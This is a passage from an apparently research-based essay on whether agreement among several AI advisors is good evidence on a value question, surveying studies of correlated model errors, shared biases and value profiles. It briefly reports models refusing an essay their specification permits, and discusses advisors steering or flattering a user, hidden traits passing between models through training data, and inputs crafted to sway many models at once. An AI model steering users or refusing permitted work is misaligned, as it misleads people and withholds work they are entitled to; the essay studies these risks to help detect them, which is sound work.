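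If similar text and training have given the trustee's five advisors much the same way of answering moral questions, their agreement provides little more evidence than one answer would, even though none copied another. How close real models come to this would have to be measured. Coady's reply doesn't help much here, because an advisor in a separate conversation hasn't assessed the others and decided to trust them. A developer might have tested another company's model before training on its output, which would be a kind of vetting. But such tests probably provide more evidence about the model's coding or mathematics than about whether it gives future people the right weight.

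Agreement between advisors who tend to make different mistakes can also be stronger evidence than agreement between independent advisors. Barnett imagines two people who are each right five times out of six but who disagree as often as those records allow. They are never both wrong about the same question, so they are right whenever they agree. Real advisors won't fit this pattern exactly, but if one usually favours present people and another future people, the trustee should give more weight to an answer of 40 from both than to the same answer from two advisors who lean the same way.

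### How the reading depends on one's view of ethics

Logic problems and questions about chickens have correct answers that don't depend on who is asking. Whether the question of how much future people matter also has such an answer depends on what ethics is about, and philosophers disagree about that.

Moral realists think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes or wants. If they are right, agreement between partly independent advisors can be evidence of those facts, just as it can be in science. Yet most people find it odd to adopt a moral view purely on someone else's word. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates this with two cases. It seems fine for Luc to believe a geography expert who tells him that Tartu is in Estonia, but it seems suspicious for John to believe that eating meat is permissible solely because Stephanie, whom he regards as a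 moral expert, told him so.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath used this contrast to challenge realism, since if there are hidden moral facts, there ought to be experts on them, just as there are in geography. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers an explanation compatible with realism, which is that deference seems suspicious when it is to a peer, someone no better placed than oneself to answer the question. If that is correct, an advisor may know far more than the trustee about demography and investment without being any better placed to say how much weight future people deserve. Its agreement with other advisors would then be some evidence about that weight, but not the kind of evidence that agreement among geographers provides about Tartu.

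The paper allows two kinds of reliance that don't seem suspicious. A person can rely on someone who knows more of the facts, such as which charity saves the most lives per dollar, or on someone who can apply shared principles with less bias, as when a teacher asks a colleague to suggest a grade for a disruptive student. The trustee could ask advisors for similar help, for instance by stating a principle about future people and asking what it implies for a particular grant. Agreement between the advisors would then be easier to interpret, because the trustee has supplied the values and can check the reasoning against them.

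Other philosophers think that moral truths depend on a person's own practical commitments. On the relativist version of this view, 65 could be right for one trustee and wrong for another. Five advisors that know only the trustee's question can't tell whether 65 is right for this one, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. The same is true if the question is what this trustee wants. A colleague who has watched the trustee make difficult decisions for twenty years might be a better guide than all five advisors. But some philosophers who reject realism, such as Christine Korsgaard, think that every agent is committed to the same basic moral law. On her view, agreement could be evidence much as it is for realists.

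The same pattern of answers can suggest steering or good advice, depending on whether there is one correct weight for everyone. Suppose two trustees with the same facts but very different commitments ask the same advisors the question. If there is one correct weight, both trustees should get roughly the same answer, and answers that shift to suit each trustee suggest flattery. If the correct weight depends on the trustee's commitments, and the advisors know those commitments, the answers should differ. In that case, if both trustees are told 65, it suggests that the advisors are pushing a view of their own.

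The model's v is the weight this trustee would reach after good reflection, which leaves open whether one weight is correct for everyone. A realist can hope that good reflection leads everyone towards the truth, while a relativist expects different people to reach different weights. Even a realist who is confident that 65 is correct shouldn't conclude that no steering took place, because an advisor could have moved the trustee to 65 by hiding every objection to it.

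### What an outside reference point adds

A shared bias cancels out whenever the trustee compares one advisor with another. To see it, the trustee needs an outside reference point, something the advisors didn't produce. One option is a record of the trustee's own view from before consulting them. If r is that earlier number, then

average answer − r = (v − r) + b + average s + average e

This time b doesn't cancel. Suppose the trustee had written down 35 and the five advisors average 65. Comparing the advisors with one another shows nothing unusual, but their average is 30 points above the trustee's record, and that difference needs an explanation.

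The record can't explain the 30-point move. If individual steering and honest differences average out to zero, the 30 points are the sum of b, the shared bias, and v − r, the change that good reflection would have produced anyway. Reflection might have taken the trustee to 60, with the bias adding 5, or only to 40, with the bias adding 25. To tell these apart, the trustee has to look at the reasons for the move.

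The trustee could also compare the advisors' answers with the foundation's charter, books written before chatbots existed, or the opinions of fellow trustees who haven't asked an AI. None of these is neutral. People alive today may benefit if foundations give little weight to future people, and that could have influenced all three. A biased reference point can still be useful if its bias has a different source from the advisors', for the same reason that partly independent experts are more useful than followers of one guru.

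The reference point must also predate the steering. Wei Dai raised a similar problem with his proposal for undoing value corruption, in which an AI would rely on idealised versions of people rather than on their current, possibly corrupted, views. He warned that corruption from before the AI switched to this design would probably never be reversed. A trustee who has talked to the same advisors for years and only now writes down 50 may be recording a number those advisors helped produce. If the advisors later answer 52, the small difference will look reassuring, even if the trustee would have said 30 before the first conversation.

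## How much does shared training weaken the check?

When advisors have similar training, their agreement is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how strongly their errors correlate. A formula from survey statistics gives the amount, and researchers have measured the correlation on questions with known answers.

### The effective number of advisors

Suppose the trustee puts many questions to n advisors. Each advisor's answers can be too high or too low, but the errors average out to zero over many questions and have variance σ². The correlation between two advisors' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both advisors always make the same error.

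If the trustee averages the n answers, the error of the average has two sources. Each of the n advisors contributes its own variance, σ². Each advisor also shares a covariance of rσ² with each of the other n − 1 advisors. Averaging divides the total by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With independent advisors, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. Dividing n by the bracket therefore gives the number of independent advisors whose average would be equally reliable:

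effective number of advisors = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive the same formula for groups of AI judges.

| Correlation r | 3 advisors count as | 5 advisors count as | 20 advisors count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
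| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between advisors' errors is r = 0.6, five advisors are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If one advisor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging five independent advisors would reduce it to 4.5. At r = 0.6, averaging five reduces it only to 8.2, so consulting four more advisors cuts the trustee's typical error by less than a fifth.

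Correlated errors from shared training make a lone steerer easier to spot. Honest advisors whose errors rise and fall together give similar answers, so an extra push from one of them stands out more. In the earlier example, an advisor answered 25 points above the average of four others, which was 2.2 standard deviations if honest errors were independent. With r = 0.6 and the same spread for each advisor, the standard deviation of that gap falls from about 11.2 to 7.1, so 25 points is 3.5 standard deviations. Agreement among the advisors is still less reassuring to the trustee when they share training.

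The formula only covers errors that vary from question to question. A constant bias that all the advisors share doesn't average out, and, as in the earlier model, comparing the advisors can't reveal it. Afrin and Shihab prove that comparing them can't reveal a shared error that varies, either.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example of a shared bias that agreement between AIs would not reveal. AI judges' ratings of how other models behaved tended to match what those models reported about themselves, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Only the human ratings, an outside reference point, exposed the bias.

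### A cause that affects every advisor at once

An average doesn't show how often all the advisors go wrong together, which matters more to a trustee who treats agreement as a sign of safety. Suppose each of three advisors has a 20 percent chance of pushing the trustee upwards. If they are independent, all three push upwards only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose part of that risk comes from a common cause, such as a flawed set of rating guidelines that all three companies copied. The common cause has a 10 percent probability, and if it occurs, all three advisors push upwards. To keep each advisor's total risk at 20 percent, each must have some chance x of pushing upwards for its own reasons when the common cause is absent:

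0.1 + 0.9x = 0.2, so x ≈ 0.111

The chance that all three push upwards is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

The chance that all the advisors push upwards is then about 10.1 percent, more than twelve times the figure for independent advisors, even though each advisor is as trustworthy as before. Adding more advisors wouldn't help much. Ten independent advisors would all push upwards about once in ten million times, but with the common cause they would still do so 10 percent of the time.

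This calculation uses a formula from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which also proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often three or more fail together. For example, suppose each of three advisors pushes upwards on half of all questions, and any two of them both push on a quarter, exactly as if they were independent. Two different patterns fit these figures. In the first, all three advisors push on a quarter of the questions and only one pushes on each of the rest. In the second, no advisor pushes on a quarter of the questions and exactly two push on each of the rest, so all three never push together.

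Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including several leading models of mid-2026, failed on the same problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted a little over 2 percent. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number, but the same pattern appeared in a smaller test on programming problems.

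The format of the question also made a large difference. When models answered 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right. When they had to write their own answers to the same questions, every model failed the same 10. In a large group, some model will usually pick the right option from a list, if only by guessing. People who ask for advice rarely provide a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all their advisors fail together. But models that all fail may give different wrong answers, and the trustee can at least take that disagreement as a warning.

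### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes, covering more than 350 models. It used two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice tests. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

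On Helm, pairs agreed on about 60 percent of these questions, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they agreed on 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than expected by chance.

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predicted agreement. Sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, after allowing for the models' accuracy and other features. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could check only on Hugging Face, raised it by 7.6 points. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13.5 points more of their shared errors than two average models did. A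 trustee who picks the best model from each of five companies may therefore get a group that makes unusually similar mistakes.

Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22 percent of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

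These agreement rates measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while r also depends on how often they fail on the same questions. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 0.60 from Helm as r in the formula for the effective number of advisors. Suppose two models each get 20 percent of questions wrong, independently. Both will be wrong on 4 percent. If they agree on 60 percent of those, they give the same wrong answer on 2.4 percent of the test, but the correlation between one being wrong and the other being wrong is still zero.

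In a smaller part of the study, Kim and colleagues did estimate a correlation of the right kind. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Rating a résumé requires judgment, so it is closer to giving advice than answering multiple-choice questions is. But the figure is probably too high. If a human rater is unusually harsh about one résumé, every model appears too generous about it, so the rater's error looks like one the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in the standard used to judge models makes their errors look more correlated than they are.

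Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between ability and shared mistakes using a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on at least 81 percent of questions by chance, so simple agreement makes good models look similar whatever their mistakes. The researchers' measure is

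(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Goel and colleagues' measure of model similarity is 0 for models that agree only as often as their accuracy implies. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options. Across 130 models, the measure rose with ability, even though they only compared models from different developers.

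Better models may make more similar mistakes because they get the easy questions right, leaving only errors on questions that are hard for every model. But Goel and colleagues found only a slight rise in similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the trend. Kim's team points out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may favour those. If so, the greater agreement between good models partly reflects good judgment.

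Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' written answers. Each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. An advisor asked to criticise a similar advisor may be too lenient in the same way.

### From correlations to effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for the effective number to a jury of models. Nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

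The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models could raise that to at most 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

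Having the models reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different ones. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Kohli estimates that comparable panels of people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, depending on the set of questions. The comparison is rough because the estimate treats people as interchangeable, drawing ten labels at random from the pooled human votes for each pair. The models' "errors" also include cases where many people disagreed with the majority too. But even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent voters.

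Juries of smaller models have also shown little benefit. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had models mark answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions as correct or incorrect. The best single models were right about 89 percent of the time, and putting three into a jury added only 0.06 percentage points. Three independent judges of that accuracy would reach about 97 percent by majority vote.

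*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Earlier research cited in the study found that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Even careful forecasters working separately would show some correlation, because an unexpected event makes them all wrong in the same direction. That can't easily explain the whole gap between models and people, though the human figures come from other questions.

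If the trustee's five advisors had the correlations found in these studies, they would count as between one and two independent advisors.

| Task | Average correlation r | Five advisors would count as |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot responses (Kohli) | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Rating résumés (Kim and colleagues) | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Forecasting events (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

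None of these tasks involved asking how much future people matter. That question has no answer key, so researchers can't calculate r for it in the same way. They need separate evidence to tell whether models share a position on values.

### Does choosing from different model families help?

A newer measurement suggests that a lower correlation can bring surprisingly little protection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models, whose internal workings anyone can examine, on statements that were true or false. They counted how often two models both accepted the same false statement. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between those errors, then

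chance that both accept = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The p₁p₂ term is the share of false statements that both models would accept even if their errors were independent. If each model accepts 20 percent of false statements, this share is 4 percent, and correlation adds r times 16 percentage points. Lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the total from about 9.8 percent to 8.2 percent. Making each model more accurate could reduce it further, because that lowers both terms.

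Gorbett and colleagues found almost exactly those correlations, with 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false statements that both models accepted was 9.8 percent within families and only slightly lower, 8.9 percent, across them. These figures come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. With a second kind of probe, the share was slightly higher for models from different families. The share was only 0.5 percent for some pairs and 29 percent for others, so the trustee would learn much more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who built the models.

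### When unanimous models are right and the answer key is wrong

All these studies count a model as wrong when it disagrees with an answer key or a human label. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined cases where almost every model disagrees with the key in the same way, using 37 models' answers to a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions. On 160 questions, all 37 models were marked wrong.

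The models often disagreed about which wrong answer to give. The share choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from near 23 percent, about what random choice would produce, to 100 percent. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which the answer key marked wrong. On six of those questions, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

If a trustee writes down 35 before consulting anyone and all five advisors then say 65, the advisors may have seen something the trustee missed, as the models did with the faulty test questions. Checking the facts settled those questions, but it won't settle this disagreement. Bradley calls the faulty questions exceptional and says the key is usually right. They make up only 6 of the 160 questions on which every model was marked wrong, so they give the trustee a reason to investigate a unanimous answer but not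 to accept it.

Bradley also gave GPT-4o nine problems without the background passage needed to answer them, repeating each problem 1,200 times. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. An answer may therefore be wrong even if it stays the same when the trustee asks again.

### Why separately trained models share errors

Companies train their models separately, but the largest models all learn from overlapping copies of the public web. If people who write online about future generations mostly argue for one side, every model trained on their writing could pick up the same leaning. Afrin and Shihab name related data, similar architectures and similar preference ratings as reasons why AI judges share errors. A model with unusual training data may make mistakes that other models don't. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was one of the few outliers among the 37 models,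 and Bradley suggests this may be because its developer trained it on computer code.

After a model has learned from web text, its developer usually trains it further on example answers and on ratings of its drafts. Raters at different companies may follow similar guidelines and so favour the same kinds of answers, as in the earlier example of raters who liked generosity towards future generations. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards shared mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, though they describe this part of the analysis as preliminary. Ratings could have an especially strong effect on answers to value questions, because there are fewer facts to check those answers against.

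Training advisors on different ratings might not be enough to make them independent. Afrin and Shihab cite 2023 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues on reward models, which score draft answers during training. Groups of these models worked better when their members differed before learning from ratings than when they differed only in that final stage. Some failures still affected every member of a group.

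Models also learn from one another's text. The web now contains a lot of chatbot output, and a developer may deliberately train a new model on a stronger one's answers, including its mistakes. This could explain why text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 make nearly identical errors, though nobody has confirmed it.

### Traits that pass between models through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's preferences, even when the output never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they call subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on the sequences. The student sometimes took on the teacher's preference and named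 cats as its favourite animal.

In their experiments, the effect largely required teacher and student to have the same base model, the version before a developer trains it further for a particular purpose. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because the number sequences carry a preference partly through features specific to the model that wrote them, and those features have less effect on a different model.

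*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares how a preference transfers within and between model families. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family, instructed to love cats, wrote a million number sequences. The researchers then trained another copy of that model and a model from Meta's Llama family on the sequences. Afterwards, the Qwen copy named cats as its favourite animal in 57 to 80 percent of answers, depending on training settings, while the Llama model did so in only a few percent. The Llama model had never named cats in 1,000 answers before training, so a little of the preference did transfer between families.

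Richer training data can carry more hidden influence. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* summarises experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which hidden influence passed between model families through ordinary language. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), student models learned from the probabilities a teacher model gave to each possible next word, instead of only the words it chose. Preferences for animals, trees and colours passed between models that had different starting points and had learned from different collections of text. A rival company would find this harder to do by accident, because it would need access to the teacher's probabilities as well as its text.

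Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The traits in these experiments were also mostly simple preferences, and a leaning for or against future people might not transfer as easily. For the trustee, the risk is greatest if two of the advisors are built on the same base model, which can happen even when different companies sell them. A bias in one could then reach the other through training data that a developer had carefully checked and found harmless.

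### Inputs that mislead several models at once

Advisors can also share weaknesses that only show up when somebody exploits them. A picture altered to fool one image classifier often fools others with different architectures, so combining several classifiers gives little protection. Something similar might happen with arguments. Suppose a company that sells century-long infrastructure projects tests many versions of its brochure on one chatbot and keeps the version that makes the chatbot recommend the highest weight for future people. That brochure might then move all five of the trustee's advisors in the same direction if the trustee shows it to them. Keeping the conversations separate wouldn't help, because every advisor would have read the same brochure.

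## Do current models already agree about values?

Researchers can measure whether models choose the same options on value questions and give the same reasons, even without knowing which answers are correct. Current models rank broad values almost identically, but they often disagree when two good aims conflict in a specific request.

### Ten models with almost the same profile

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) started with 3,000 Reddit posts about users' problems, mostly with work, money, study, relationships or ethics. For each post, two language models wrote actions that expressed ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, security, tradition and power. The researchers arranged the actions into 15,000 questions, each with four options that expressed different values. In one post, a parent was upset that an ex-partner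 planned to introduce their young son to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. The options included insisting on a say in all such plans and proposing a meeting to revisit what the parents had agreed.

Ten models answered, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. Huang and colleagues counted how often each model chose each value, which gave every model a profile of ten numbers. The correlation between any two models' profiles was between 0.99 and 1.00.

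The models agreed less when they described their own values by rating how well 40 short statements fitted them. Most pairs of profiles correlated above 0.85, but Gemini's correlation with the others averaged only 0.70. The models' descriptions of their values also correlated only weakly with their choices, at 0.32 on average. Asking an advisor what it values is therefore a poor way to find out what it will recommend.

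People varied far more. Among 47 Americans who took the same tests, the correlation between two people's choices ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this spread is noise, because each person answered only about 107 of the questions. Each value came up about 43 times per person, so chance alone could easily shift the share of times a person chose it by 6 or 7 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for a model that answered all 15,000 questions. People also changed their answer to about 30 percent of the questions that came up twice. They would probably look more alike if each had answered thousands of questions, though Huang and colleagues don't estimate by how much.

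These models date from 2025 or earlier. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) scores newer ones on the same ten values, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The published scores for those two models correlate at about 0.98 under neutral prompts, but only about 0.35 under prompts that took a perspective against each value. DeepSeek's score for universalism, which is concern for everyone's welfare, fell from 2.09 to −2.04, while GPT-5.6's fell only from 1.75 to 0.62. If the trustee asks a leading question and the advisors' answers diverge, the reason may only be that one advisor is easier to lead.

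### What the averages hide

Two advisors can have identical profiles and still disagree often. Suppose each answers 100 dilemmas that set caring for others against personal freedom, and each chooses caring 60 times. They may not have chosen it in the same dilemmas, so they could disagree on as many as 80 of the 100. Huang and colleagues don't report how often two models chose the same action, so the models could disagree about many individual dilemmas despite the near-perfect correlations.

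The human results show that averaging can hide large individual differences. The 47 people differed widely from one another, yet their average profile correlated with the models' average profile at 0.99. One likely reason is that the actions written for some values were better advice. In the dispute about the girlfriend, people with many different values could sensibly propose a meeting, while insisting on a say could easily make the dispute worse. A profile averaged over thousands of such choices partly reflects which values tend to produce sensible advice.

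Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared single judgments by giving people and models 500 short moral questions, such as whether an action was wrong or an excuse was reasonable. Any two of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict about 91 percent of the time on average, compared with about 88 percent for two people. Each question had only two possible answers, so random guesses would match about half the time. On questions like these, models agree with one another slightly more than people do, but much less than one might expect from a correlation of 0.99.

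The remaining differences are systematic. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten leading models on 18 dilemmas, each presented in several forms. The models ranked the dilemmas in broadly the same order, and a model that departed from the consensus usually did so regardless of wording. If one of the trustee's advisors keeps answering 20 points above the others after several rewordings, the gap is unlikely to be chance, but it might still reflect an honest minority view.

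### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Multiple-choice questions limit how different two answers can be. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested models on 100 requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto for a social media page. The study collected 50 responses per request from each model and scored how similar they were in meaning. The average score for two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses paired at random.

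Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too easy a comparison. Any two responses to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will look similar even if one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas, the typical similarity score was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as for the least similar pairs of models in the original study. Jiang and colleagues have since revised their paper to describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

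Some convergence remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 responses used a river. But neither team has matching human responses, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. These results also concern ideas and wording, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

Psychotherapy cases are closer to the trustee's problem, because good therapists can read the same case in several ways and there is no answer key. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) had 16 models from ten families write up 15 invented cases as a clinical supervisor would. On average, the 16 write-ups of a case contained as much variety as 1.69 completely different ones would. One model asked repeatedly about the same case reached 1.43, so using 16 models instead of one added only about a quarter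 of a distinct reading.

Schaeffer's objection applies here too. Every model had to write 600 to 800 words in Spanish under the same headings, which makes any two write-ups look alike, and the researchers did not collect write-ups from human supervisors for comparison. That objection less easily explains why a different model stood furthest from the rest when the researchers changed which other models were in the group. An advisor that looks like an outlier to the trustee might therefore seem ordinary when compared with four different advisors.

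### Where models split

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement among models to find weak points in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They took 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wanted a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

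Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. For each request, another model wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and placed every response on it. Of 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced strong disagreement across most of the models.

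The trustee shouldn't expect advisors to disagree this often in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues wrote the requests to be hard, and made extra versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one value. When they thinned out similar requests, they favored those that models disagreed on more. In many requests, the main question was also whether a model should do what the user asked, so some of the disagreement is between a model that refused and one that complied.

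Both results can be right, because models may agree about which values usually matter more and about most common dilemmas, but disagree where their developers' guidance is missing or contradictory. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this. They used three models as judges to check whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. The judges found a problem with all five responses in 0.7 percent of the scenarios where the five models largely agreed, and in 9.7 percent of those where they disagreed most.

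Some of those scenarios involved conflicting rules, such as assuming that users have good intentions while also avoiding harm. Others involved rules that left too much open to interpretation. For example, when a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The specification calls for an objective point of view but doesn't make clear what that would be in this case.

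This evidence covers only one company's specification. The judges also agreed only moderately about what it required, with a score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. And models sometimes agree on a response that departs from the specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they should present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

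Some of the disagreements follow company lines. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, responses from Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, those from Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and those from OpenAI's models efficiency. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment where six models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. The models kept a common core of values, but four added a distinctive emphasis, such as humility about what one knows (Claude Opus) or the user's autonomy (GPT-5.1).

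Models also differ in which values they emphasize when they suggest ways out of a dilemma. According to *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), protection was the main value in 22.7 percent of GPT-5's suggestions for people seeking advice and 11.3 percent of Claude 4.5's.

The clearest evidence that models differ by more than chance comes from political judgments. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), several models scored 40 presidential actions twice a day for 30 days. A model's two scores for one action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, depending on the model, while scores from two different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The exception was two settings of one Claude Opus model, which differed by only 0.38 points, so a trustee gains little by consulting one model under two settings.

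### A narrower range than people's

Models can disagree with one another and still cover only a small part of the range of human views. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 American adults and 23 models the same ten scenarios. Each scenario forced a choice between two of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little saved and no new job wanted help with a resignation letter after a bad day at work. Writing the letter as requested favoured autonomy, and talking through the consequences first favoured helpfulness.

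Nine of the models put safety first, seven honesty and seven equity, so comparing them would reveal real differences. But none put autonomy or helpfulness first, while 37 percent of the people did. Mitic and colleagues calculate that the models' profiles fill about 2 percent of the space that the human profiles fill. This makes the gap sound larger than it is, because the space has four dimensions, and a group spread about 39 percent as widely as people in each one would fill only 0.39⁴, or about 2 percent, of the space.

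The models may also be getting more alike. In five of six model families, newer versions gave less weight to autonomy than older ones. Most of the drop came from two scenarios where little was at stake, the resignation letter and a request about satire. In those scenarios, DeepSeek's oldest model chose autonomy 67 percent of the time and its newest 3 percent, while the newest GPT, Gemini and Llama models never chose it. Two scenarios are weak evidence of a trend. But in the satire scenario, 74 percent of people favoured autonomy and most of the models did not, and a trustee who compared only the models would have missed this difference.

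### The language of the question

Most of these studies used English. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 openly available models on moral questions in six languages and found that a model's judgments often changed with the language. For one set of questions, speakers of each language had also given their judgments. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' agreement with the majority of those speakers was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

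The models' reasons changed much less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues examined the reasons given by the best-performing model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B, which reasoned mainly about overall consequences in five of the six languages and leaned towards duty only in Hindi. So the model didn't simply adopt the moral outlook of whoever spoke the language, and some of the different verdicts may come from weaker skill in Arabic or Hindi.

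The effect may also be smaller in the biggest models. The models Farid tested had at most 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When Huang and colleagues gave their ten models the values questionnaire in English and Chinese, each model's two profiles correlated at 0.95 or more, though the profiles are averages and could hide changes on single questions. Still, if the trustee asks one advisor in English and a colleague asks another in Hindi, a gap between the answers may come from the language rather than from either advisor's values.

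### The same verdict for different reasons

People and models can agree on a verdict but disagree about why it is right. Machidon and colleagues asked both for their verdicts and their reasons. In one question, someone says that a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people said the theft was irrelevant to the duty to pay, but all the models classed the excuse as morally wrong, which is a judgment about the theft.

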